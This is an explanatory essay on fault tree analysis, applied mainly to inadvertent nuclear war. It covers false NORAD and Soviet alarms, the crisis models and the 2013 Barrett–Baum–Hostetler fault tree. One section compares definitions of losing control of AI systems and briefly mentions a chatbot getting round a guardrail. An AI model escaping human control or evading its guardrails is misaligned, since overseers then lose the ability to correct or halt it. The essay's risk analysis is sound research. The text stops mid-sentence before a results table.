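# Fault trees for inadvertent nuclear war and for AI loss of control

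## Fault trees, inadvertent launch and loss of control explained

A fault tree is a diagram that works backward from one unwanted event to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Engineers use one when an accident is too rare for them to estimate its probability from past cases. Even if the accident has never happened, its possible causes, such as a stuck valve or a false alarm, may have happened often enough for someone to keep records. The tree shows how these causes combine, so engineers can calculate the probability of the accident from the probabilities of its causes.

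Fault tree analysis was first used on missiles, then on nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Analysts have since applied it to inadvertent nuclear war, in which a state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They have also applied it, more tentatively, to AI loss of control, in which, roughly, people cannot bring an AI system under control before it does serious harm. Neither has happened on a catastrophic scale, which makes the method attractive for both subjects but also makes its results hard to check.

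### The method on a small example

The engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories who devised the fault tree explained it in a study using the example of a domestic hot-water tank. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, a contractors' manual from the early 1960s, reprints long passages from that study. The unwanted event, here a burst tank, is called the "top event" because it is at the top of the tree. The burner heats the water without stopping if the temperature sensor fails to signal the controller, the controller fails to work the gas valve, or the gas valve fails to close. Even then, a relief valve should let the pressure out, so the tank bursts only if the relief valve has failed and at least one of the heating faults has occurred.

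An OR gate joins the heating faults, since any one of them is enough. An AND gate joins the OR gate's output to the relief valve failure, since a burst needs both. In Boolean notation, where addition means "or" and multiplication means "and", the whole tree is F = A(B + C + D), where F is the burst, A is the failure of the relief valve, and B, C and D are the failures of the sensor, the controller and the gas valve.

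In this example, each part has an invented probability of failing within a year: 0.01 for the relief valve, 0.02 for the sensor, 0.01 for the controller and 0.02 for the gas valve. At an OR gate, small probabilities approximately add, giving 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. The exact figure is 0.049, because the sum double-counts years with two faults. At an AND gate, independent probabilities multiply, so the tank bursts with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or in one year out of 2,000.

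A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the top event, with none that could be left out. The tank has three, each pairing failure of the relief valve with one heating fault. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recommends examining these sets before doing any arithmetic, because a set with only one member means that a single failure can cause the disaster. Analysts usually calculate the top event's probability by adding the probabilities of the cut sets. The cut sets also show where spending would reduce risk most. Halving the relief valve's failure rate halves the risk of a burst, while halving the controller's reduces it by only a tenth.

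Bell's engineers saw that an answer of this kind is still too high because it ignores the order of the failures. If the burner sticks while the relief valve works, water floods the basement and somebody turns off the gas. The tank bursts only if the relief valve failed first and nobody noticed. With small, constant failure rates, either order is equally likely, so the true figure is about 0.00025. The engineers also calculated how much inspection reduces the probability that two faults coincide. Checking one component once, halfway through the period, reduces it by a quarter, and nine evenly spaced checks reduce it by 45 percent. Checking only one of the two components can never reduce it by more than half, however frequent the checks. To the engineers' surprise, it made no difference whether they checked the reliable component or the unreliable one.

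A fault tree has limits that better calculation cannot fix. It treats every event as either happening or not, so it has no natural way to represent a valve that half opens. It also includes only the faults that the analyst judged realistic, as Stamatelatos and colleagues stress, so the total leaves out any cause that nobody thought of.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from one initiating event and follows the possible successes and failures forward to every outcome; the example in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) is an alarm that may mean an incoming missile. Each step has a branch probability, which is the probability of that step given the steps before it. Analysts often use the two diagrams together, with an event tree for the course of the accident and a fault tree for the chance that a particular safeguard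 fails along the way. The combined practice is probabilistic risk assessment. (Stamatelatos and colleagues call the backward method deductive and the forward one inductive. The National Academies have the labels the other way round, so "backward" and "forward" are safer words.)

### Rates, shared causes and failures that never happened

False alarms recur, and for recurring events a yearly rate is more useful than a probability. Suppose that events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate of x per year. The chance of none in a short interval dt is 1 − x dt, and multiplying such chances together over t years gives e^(−xt). The probability of at least one event is therefore

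P = 1 − e^(−xt).

An event with a rate of 0.01 per year has a 1 percent probability of occurring within one year, 9.5 percent within ten years and 63 percent within a hundred. When the rate x multiplied by the time t is small, the probability P is almost equal to xt.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, carry such rates up a fault tree by two rules. Rates add at an OR gate. At an AND gate the analyst multiplies a rate by the conditional probabilities of the other things that must go wrong. In symbols,

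x = Σ xᵢ · pᵢ₁ · pᵢ₂ · …

where i runs over the kinds of initiating event. Say, again with invented numbers, that one kind of false alarm arises twice a year, that one in a hundred of these reaches the national leaders, and that leaders would launch in response to one in fifty of those that reach them. That route contributes 2 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0004 launches per year. A rarer but more convincing kind of alarm arises once in twenty years and reaches the leaders one time in five, which adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The total is 0.0006 per year, or a little under 2 percent over thirty years. The last factor has to be the probability of launch given an alarm serious enough to reach the leaders. The probability of launch given any alarm at all is a much smaller number, and using it here would count the same filter twice.

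A lasting condition enters the product as the fraction of time it is present. A crisis that arises once in twenty years and lasts a fifth of a year is present 1 percent of the time. Duration also matters when combining two faults that each have a rate, because multiplying the rates alone gives a quantity per year squared, not a rate. In Boeing's version of the rule, two faults with rates λ₁ and λ₂ and durations τ₁ and τ₂ coincide at a rate of λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂). If each occurs once a year and lasts two days, they overlap about once in ninety years, but this rises to about once in six years if each goes unnoticed for a month.

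Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, and that assumption can be badly wrong. If three relief valves each have a 0.01 probability of failing, and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is one in a million. But if the valves came from the same factory batch, and one batch in a thousand has a defect that disables every valve in it, the probability is about one in a thousand. The second and third valves then add much less safety than the multiplication suggests. When several safeguards fail from one shared cause, it is called common-cause failure.

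A cruder version of the error occurs when the same event appears in two branches of the tree, even without a hidden defect. If the top event requires both "A or B" and "A or C", and A, B and C each have a probability of 0.01, multiplying the two branches gives about 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But A alone satisfies both branches, so the right answer is just over 0.01, about 25 times higher. Boeing's mathematicians proved that ignoring a repeated event below an AND gate always makes the answer too low. Below an OR gate, the answer is either right or too high.

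That leaves the steps which have never failed. A leader has never launched on a false alarm, and zero divided by the number of alarms is zero, which no one believes to be the probability. The usual remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the record, treat every value of the failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, so after n clean trials the density of p becomes

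f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n,

where the factor n + 1 makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The mean of this distribution is 1/(n + 2).

This zero-failure estimate is reasonable when n is large. After 98 trials without a failure, for example, the mean failure probability is one in a hundred. When n is small, the estimate is startlingly high. The mean is one third after one trial without a failure and one half before any trials, because the uniform prior treats failure and success as equally likely. With few trials, the estimate depends mostly on this prior. It also depends on what the analyst counts as a trial, which is a matter of judgement for nuclear alarms. Barrett and colleagues use the formula but concede that such methods are better suited to giving a range than a best estimate.

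### From accidental launch to inadvertent war

The fault tree comes from engineering work on the American nuclear arsenal. Bell had to judge whether the electronics that controlled the Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile, could fire one by accident. Its *Launch Control Safety Study*, dated 15 September 1962, traced the ignition of the first-stage motor back through relays, decoders and stray code signals. Boeing then extended the analysis to the next version of the missile and had the firms that built its parts draw trees for their own equipment. A later Boeing manual on aircraft design also credits Bell with conceiving the technique in 1962. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) places its origin in the nuclear industry, but that industry's landmark study, the Reactor Safety Study, came out in 1975, 13 years after Bell's.

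Bell's engineers warned that people tend to put faith in definite numbers and forget the "shaky foundations". They called the study's own figures "not sacred" and valued them mainly for identifying the critical parts of the system. They were this cautious even though the tree's basic events were component failures, many of them with measured rates. Boeing's definition of a fault even excluded human intervention, whereas a tree for mistaken war has to put a human decision near the very top.

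The meaning of "inadvertent launch" has changed, which can mislead readers. In the Bell and Boeing documents, it means a missile firing because equipment has failed, which later writers call an accidental launch. Barrett and colleagues group accidental launch with unauthorised launch because in both a weapon is launched without direction from the leaders. In an accidental launch, nobody handling the weapon intends to fire it, while an unauthorised launch is the intentional act of someone with no right to order it. In a deliberate attack, the leaders order a launch with an accurate understanding of the facts, whereas in an inadvertent one, in the later sense, they order it because they mistakenly believe they are striking back. This can happen even if every machine and officer does exactly what the procedure requires.

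Better locks and codes protect against accidental and unauthorised launch but do little to prevent inadvertent war. That risk depends on the quality of the warning, the time available to check it and the readiness of leaders to believe it. Real crises blur the categories somewhat. Barrett and colleagues note that brinkmanship is the intentional manipulation of risks that would otherwise be accidental or inadvertent.

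### What counts as losing control of an AI

"Loss of control" has a less settled meaning. The narrowest definitions cover only losses that are permanent or nearly so. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording to reserve emergency planning for catastrophes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 edition as describing a permanent and irrecoverable loss. This is slightly too strong, because the edition's definition also includes losses that are "extremely costly" to reverse.

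Regulators have defined loss of control more broadly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers cases where people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It does not require the loss to be irreversible, so a temporary one might qualify. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further and includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a definition in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which can cover an AI that is merely erratic. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that under definitions this broad, a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically counts as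 loss of control.

A third approach treats loss of control as a spectrum. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, plots twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic impact as a rough proxy for both. It divides them into three categories with approximate boundaries. Deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; and strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.

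The spectrum is probably the best of these for describing incidents. It cannot serve as the top event of a fault tree as it stands, because a top event must either happen or not. The analyst has to choose a threshold, and that choice largely determines the result. The yearly probability is close to 1 if every evaded guardrail counts, but if only extinction counts, there can be no past cases on which to base an estimate.

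Here, loss of control means a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or halt an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. Carlucci and colleagues use a similar definition, but limit it to AI systems working inside the company that develops them and to the changes those systems make to the company's code, infrastructure and procedures. The loss need not be permanent, so a case still counts if people regain control after the damage is done. The definition covers what Stix and colleagues call bounded and strict loss of control, but excludes most of what they call deviation. Timing is part of the definition because an off switch that works too late to prevent the harm does not give people control, just as proof that an alarm was false does not help a leader who receives it after the launch.

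## False alarms in nuclear warning systems and the first models built on them

To build a fault tree for inadvertent war, an analyst has to know how often false alarms arise and how many get past each check. Both figures are public for the United States around 1980, because the warning system sorted alarms into stages and the Senate investigated after two embarrassing failures. Researchers soon used them to calculate how likely it was that leaders would not find out in time that an alarm was false.

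### From a sensor to the president

Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile shortly after launch. Ground radars detect the missile itself, several minutes later if it is land-based. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe this pairing as a deliberate cross-check, since something that causes a false reading on an infrared sensor will not necessarily cause one on a radar. Most of the data went first to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. Warnings of submarine missiles also went straight from the sensors to all four posts.

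An ambiguous signal led to a missile display conference, a call among the duty officers at the command posts. The call ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first measures to protect the forces. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president. No missile attack conference had taken place when Hart and Goldwater reported, and no American case is known since.

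The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) describes stricter rules, under which a threat assessment conference usually means that one type of sensor has indicated a launch and another type has confirmed it. NORAD reports high confidence only if at least two separate ground radars confirm the launch, and in normal times only a high-confidence report leads to an attack conference.

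Practice was looser than this. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and at least three of them began without two sensors agreeing. On 3 October 1979 a single radar reported a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine missile. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from computers while the sensors showed nothing. The other conference, in March 1980, followed a real launch of four Soviet submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser that the "fan" of possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. So a threat assessment conference shows only that somebody thought senior officers should be on the line, and the alarm may not have passed any fixed test.

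### The alarm counts

In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences, held for events such as a change in a sensor's position, and 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. The models exclude the routine conferences. Barrett and colleagues give annual counts of 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255 for the rest from 1977 to 1983. If these are in chronological order, as the 78 for 1979 suggests, the number rose almost sixfold. Three of those years had two threat assessment conferences each and the other four had none, which is a total of 6, or about one for every 170 of the 999 non-routine display conferences.

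The count of six threat assessment conferences depends on the source. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, includes one for an alarm on 6 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater leave it out, and a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that officers kept the alarm below that level. Including it would bring the number of these conferences in 1980 to three.

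A more serious gap is that the display conferences mostly record what the sensors detected. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen thought these might occur two or three times a year. At that rate there would have been three to five such faults in the eighteen months to June 1980, and two of them led to threat assessment conferences. Over the same months, the 147 conferences on possible threats included only two sensor alarms that reached that level. Equipment faults were much rarer but, by this rough estimate, each was far more likely to escalate, so dividing six by 999 mixes two very different kinds of event.

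### Four alarms and what stopped them

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, the alarm of 9 November 1979 happened because software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. The software was running as a test on NORAD's computers, and NORAD could never reproduce exactly how it reached the display. The collection corrects the well-known story that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one.

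*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the alarm for President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, and NORAD's staff could not at first tell that they weren't real. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers there and at the Strategic Air Command, who had their own feed from the sensors, noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Conference participants judged the alarm false in under six minutes and saw no need for an attack conference. An Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, puts NORAD's own assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

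The second alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. The command's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too. A faulty chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos in the missile counts in NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending.

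According to Hart and Goldwater, all the posts realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedure for such a conference included preparing a command aircraft in the Pacific for flight, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening. The incident is counted among the six most serious alarms of the period, although the people involved had already concluded that it was false by the time it reached that level.

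NORAD then ran the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false attack warning recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD afterwards changed its routine line-check message, which had been an attack report with zeros filled in. Brown later told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests.

Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that agreement between two sensors does not protect against a fault downstream of the sensors. In both American cases, the safeguard that worked was the direct line, which let officers compare what NORAD was seeing with the raw warning data.

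On 26 September 1983, new Soviet warning satellites falsely indicated that several missiles had been launched from American territory. Barrett attributes this to reflected sunlight. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, decided that the alarm was false and reported this to the command centre above him. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a threat assessment conference that went no further.

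In the standard account, Petrov's judgement averted a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, agrees that such an alarm could have started the decisions leading to a strike, but describes several more steps in the Soviet procedure. The General Staff would have validated the alarm and set up a call among the top political and military leaders. The leaders could then have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not itself launch any weapons. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after confirmation, the leaders could have chosen not to respond.

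In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that apparently looked like a submarine-launched missile. The rocket was real, so the alarm didn't require a malfunction, and rechecking the data would still have shown a rocket. Barrett suggests that even a single rocket got high-level attention because Russian leaders feared a single nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to an attack conference at which the leaders decided not to launch. By that reading, it is the only case in their record where leaders faced that decision, but the evidence is poorer than for the American alarms. Podvig warns that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident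 that the most serious incidents have come to light.

Analysts still disagree about whether such a record shows good safeguards or good luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the American alarms could have turned out worse if they had occurred during a political crisis or coincided with Soviet missile tests. The first models were attempts to quantify the chance of such a coincidence.

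### The race between decision and resolution

Barbara Marsh developed one of these models in her thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, *The probability of accidental nuclear war* (1985). She cites six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980 as her motive, presumably the six threat assessment conferences. She set out to establish the order and timing of events in the warning system and how much time they leave for a decision. In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Wallace, Crissey and Sennott then estimated the danger during a crisis.

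The decision time is the period between an alarm and the point at which an incoming attack, if there is one, could prevent a coordinated reply. The resolution time is how long officers take after the alarm to establish that it is false. If they do so within the decision time, the incident is over. Otherwise leaders have to choose between launching and waiting without knowing whether they are under attack.

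The decision time depends on the missile and on how much evidence leaders require before they start deciding whether to launch. Under a policy of "launch on warning", a warning from one type of sensor, satellite or radar, is enough. "Launch under attack" requires warnings from both, which screens out more false alarms but leaves several fewer minutes to decide. Barrett and colleagues took the following values, in minutes, from Wallace and colleagues. Each cell gives the best guess, with the pessimistic and optimistic values in brackets.

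| Country and apparent attack | Launch under attack | Launch on warning |
|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | 15.25 (8 to 22.5) | 20.25 (15 to 25.5) |
| United States, submarine missiles | 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3.25 (0 to 5.5) |
| Soviet Union or Russia, land-based missiles | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Soviet Union or Russia, submarine missiles | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

The short times in the models have some basis in real events. Colonel William Odom took the White House end of the telephone call during the false submarine alarm of October 1979. He wrote afterwards that it made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

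For the other clock, Barrett and colleagues use an average of between 1 and 6 minutes, most likely 3.5, drawing on the same paper and on separate work by Linn Sennott. They assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. If the average resolution time is y and the decision time is w, the probability that an alarm is still unresolved when the decision time runs out is

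p = e^(−w/y).

If alarms last 3.5 minutes on average, 18 percent last longer than six minutes and 10 percent longer than eight, so the alarm of November 1979 was not exceptionally long by this standard. Only 0.3 percent outlast the 20.25 minutes of decision time that an American president might have against land-based missiles. About 40 percent outlast the 3.25 minutes for submarine missiles, and every alarm outlasts a decision time of zero. If the average alarm lasts six minutes, the share that outlasts 20.25 minutes rises from 0.3 to 3.4 percent.

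### Why a crisis changes the odds

In a crisis, an unresolved alarm from one sensor might be enough for a launch, although in quiet times it should not be, because a second type of sensor has to confirm it. Bruce Blair, an analyst of nuclear command systems whom Barrett and colleagues quote, found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two of the three justified high confidence that an attack was under way. Strategic intelligence was the general judgement of how likely the enemy was to attack. In a grave crisis that indication would already be positive, so one false alarm from a satellite or radar would supply the second. An unexplained sensor outage could also supply it, since NORAD worried about sabotage and was prepared to treat such an outage during a crisis as a sign of attack.

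The crisis rule makes a large difference. Without it, two false alarms have to overlap by chance, which is the case Sennott's essay *Overlapping False Alarms* is named after. If x alarms arrive per year and each takes an average of y years to resolve, a new one arrives before an earlier one is resolved about x²y times a year. With 143 alarms a year, the average for 1977 to 1983, and 3.5 minutes to resolve each, this happens once in seven years, which is a chance of about 1 percent in any given month. The chance is smaller still for two alarms that seem to confirm each other, since these have to come from different types of sensor.

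With the crisis rule, each alarm is dangerous by itself if it outlasts the decision time. For a crisis of length t, the probability of at least one such alarm is

P = 1 − e^(−xtp).

A thirty-day crisis at the same rate would produce about 12 alarms. If every alarm seems to show land-based missiles heading for the United States, and the policy is launch on warning, P is just under 4 percent. If every alarm seems to show submarine-launched missiles, P is 99 percent. The result therefore depends on the mix of apparent attacks, which the alarm counts don't show.

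Wallace and colleagues concluded that, if both sides were ready to launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack. The simple formula gives 50 percent for a thirty-day crisis when the decision time is about ten minutes, which lies between the two American cases. Their figure is therefore reasonable given these inputs, but fairly small changes in the inputs would raise or lower it substantially.

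### How far the 50 percent goes

This figure is the probability that a bad enough alarm occurs during a long crisis in which both sides are prepared to launch on warning. It is not the probability of war, because it leaves out the chance that leaders would respond to the alarm by ordering a launch. If they would do so 1 percent of the time, such a crisis carries a 0.5 percent risk of war; if they would do so half the time, the risk is 25 percent. The alarm record can't be used to estimate how often leaders would launch, and calculating a yearly risk also requires the frequency of crises. Barrett and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate that frequency or consider other events that might look like an attack. The 2013 fault tree supplies both the launch probability and the frequency of crises.

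The assumption about launch policy is also open to challenge. Wallace and colleagues thought that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them to launch on warning. Podvig finds that Soviet planners had considered this policy and rejected it, because they had no radars far enough forward to give them time to launch and they expected enough missiles to survive an attack. The assumption in one Soviet document was that only about 15 percent of the mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved toward launching during an attack, but its procedure still relied on detecting nuclear explosions first. If Podvig is right, the zeros for the Soviet Union in the table are deadlines that its leaders did not intend to meet, and the Soviet share of the risk in these models is much too high. Present-day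 Russia may be different. Since 2020 its published doctrine has mentioned reliable data on a missile launch as a ground for using nuclear weapons, although Podvig doubts that launch on warning is the preferred option.

Alarms in a crisis may not resemble the ones in the record. The models use an alarm rate and a resolution time from years when the two countries had no confrontation as serious as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That crisis came before the warning satellites and before NORAD linked its warning systems in the 1970s, so nobody has seen how the linked systems work in a crisis that serious. Officers who regard a broken sensor as possible sabotage will have more alarms to deal with, and they may take longer to dismiss each one.

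The formula also assumes that alarms are independent, like the component failures in a simple fault tree, but the two alarms of June 1980 were not. The same chip caused both within four days, and the second occurred because NORAD was looking for the cause of the first.

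## The 2013 fault tree for a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia

Barrett and colleagues wanted a yearly probability of inadvertent war, so they had to estimate how often crises arise and how often leaders would launch on a false alarm. They also added two routes to war that Wallace and colleagues had left out: a launch on a false alarm when relations are calm, and a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the rival power.

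Little public information is available on Russia, so the 2013 fault tree treats Russia's warning system and launch procedure as roughly equivalent to the American ones, and assumes that these have stayed much the same since about 1975. The equivalence is doubtful because Podvig describes extra steps in the Soviet procedure. The model uses American alarm counts for both countries.

### From the top event down to the alarms

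The top event is a launch by either country in response to mistaken signs of a nuclear attack. Directly below it, an OR gate joins launches during low tension and launches during a crisis. These need separate branches because a crisis changes both the rules for confirming an alarm and how ready leaders are to believe it.

The low-tension branch has an AND gate at the top, so a mistaken launch requires all of its conditions. There must be no crisis at the time, and an alarm must be serious enough for a threat assessment conference. Officers must then escalate to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president, and the leaders must decide to launch. The alarm has an OR gate below it because it can come from ordinary causes (weather, a faulty chip, wild animals) or from a terrorist explosion that resembles a missile attack.

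The crisis branch has the same structure but its own probabilities of promotion and launch, and it has an extra source of alarms. Because one sensor can be enough in a crisis, a display conference that is still unresolved when the decision time runs out counts the same as a threat assessment conference, and officers may promote it. Barrett and colleagues assume that leaders would at least wait until the decision time ran out before launching on such an alarm.

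Leaving terrorism aside, the whole tree condenses into one equation for the yearly rate of mistaken launches:

x = (1 − c) · r · q₀ · L₀ + c · (r + d · u) · q₁ · L₁

Here c is the fraction of time spent in crisis, r is the number of threat assessment conferences per year, d is the number of display conferences per year, and u is the share of display conferences that last longer than the decision time. Officers promote an alarm with probability q, and leaders then launch with probability L. Subscript 0 marks low tension and subscript 1 marks a crisis.

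Barrett and colleagues run the model in two versions, because many analysts assume that no leader would believe an alarm during a period of low tension. "Danger Calm", their base case, includes both the low-tension and crisis branches. "Safe Calm" deletes the low-tension branch, so a mistaken launch can happen only during a crisis.

### Where the inputs come from

The fault tree's estimate of how often crises occur draws on work by the engineer Martin Hellman. If the Cuban missile crisis was the only real crisis in fifty years, the rate is 0.02 per year. Counting some lesser confrontations gives three in fifty years, or 0.06 per year. The lowest value is zero, in case such crises can no longer happen. These three values define a triangular distribution, which peaks at 0.02 and falls in a straight line on each side, reaching zero probability density at 0 and 0.06.

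Deciding what to count requires judgement. American forces also went on raised alert during the Middle East war of October 1973 and on 11 September 2001, and Soviet forces did so during the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the tensions of late 1983. The *Appendix and Supplement* treats the 1973 alert as more dangerous than peacetime but arguably not comparable to the Cuban missile crisis.

A crisis in the model lasts between 13 and 30 days. The lower limit is the time from the Kennedy administration's discovery of the missiles in Cuba to the settlement, and the upper limit is how long American forces stayed on high alert. Multiplying the average yearly probability of a crisis (0.027) by the average length (21.5 days) gives an average of about 14 hours of crisis per year, or 0.16 percent of the time.

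The alarm rates come from NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983. On each run, the computer picks one of the seven yearly totals of display conferences, which range from 43 to 255. It also sets the number of threat assessment conferences to either zero, with probability 4/7, or two, with probability 3/7.

The share of display conferences that outlast the decision time is again u = e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time for launch on warning and y is the mean resolution time. At the best-guess values, this share is 0.3 percent for land-based missiles and 40 percent for submarine missiles in the United States, and 1 percent and 100 percent in Russia. The alarm counts are not broken down by country or missile type, so the model gives each country an equal chance of receiving an alarm and lets the proportion that suggests land-based missiles vary from 0 to 1. On average, about 35 percent of display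 conferences are not resolved in time, or about 50 per year in each country if the crisis lasted all year.

For terrorism, Barrett and colleagues use a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar asked national security experts how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world within ten years. The answer with the most weight in the model is 5 percent, which is equivalent to a rate of 0.005 per year. They multiply the rate by 0.79, because 79 percent of respondents expected the attacker to be a terrorist group rather than a government. They then multiply by the probabilities that the attack hits the United States or Russia, that it resembles a missile attack by the other, and that officers promote the alarm. The model gives each of these three probabilities a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which Barrett and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". Their product averages one eighth, so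 the 5 percent answer becomes about 0.0005 alarms per year at the level of the president.

The model uses the zero-failure formula to estimate the probability that an ordinary alarm is promoted to an attack conference, because no ordinary alarm since 1975 has been. The probability that such an alarm leads to a launch at low tension is based on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russian leaders did not launch. With one trial, the zero-failure estimate has a mean of one third. There are no cases from a crisis, so the model uses the uniform prior, which has a mean of one half.

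| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis, probability per year | Triangular: 0, 0.02, 0.06 | None to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | Uniform: 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Display conferences per year | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255 | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences per year | 0 (4 in 7) or 2 (3 in 7) | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Mean resolution time | Triangular: 1, 3.5, 6 minutes | Wallace and colleagues; Sennott |
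| Share of alarms suggesting land-based missiles | Uniform: 0 to 1 | No data |
| Promotion of an ordinary alarm | Zero-failure estimate | No promotions since 1975 |
| Launch at low tension | Mean 1/3 | One case, 1995 |
| Launch in a crisis | Uniform: 0 to 1, mean 1/2 | No cases |
| Three terrorism factors | Each uniform: 0 to 1 | No data |

Half the rows in this table give a prior with little or no evidence added. These rows include every step between a serious alarm and a launch, where a reader would most want evidence.

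### The results

The computer draws 10,000 sets of inputs and calculates the launch probability for each, which produces a distribution. In the base case, the mean is 0.02 per year and the median is 0.009. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.0002 to 0.07, or from one war in 5,000 years to one in 14. If launch at low tension is impossible, the mean falls to 0.01, the median falls to 0.003, and the interval becomes 0.00001 to 0.05. A minority of runs with high launch and promotion probabilities pull the means well above the medians. Barrett and colleagues report nearly everything to one significant digit to avoid an impression of precision.

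About half of the mean risk in the base case therefore comes from crises, although the model has the two countries in crisis for only 14 hours in an average year. This makes an hour of crisis several hundred times more dangerous than an hour of calm. The other half of the risk, which comes from calm periods, is more contentious because it depends on leaders being willing to believe in a surprise attack when nothing in the news would explain one.

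Terrorism contributes little. In the base case, the median rate of false alarms that reach the leaders is 0.01 per year from ordinary causes and 0.0006 per year from terrorist attacks. In Safe Calm, the terrorist figure drops to less than one in a million per year, because the explosion has to happen during a crisis by chance. Barrett and colleagues concede that the timing might not be chance, since terrorists could wait for a crisis or the explosion could start one.

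They also use the tree to compare two ways of reducing the risk. David Mosher and colleagues at RAND had proposed keeping missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Podvig had proposed in 2006 that both countries take their forces off alert for part of the time, in secret, so that an attacker could never be sure of catching them unready. These are the resulting medians, per year:

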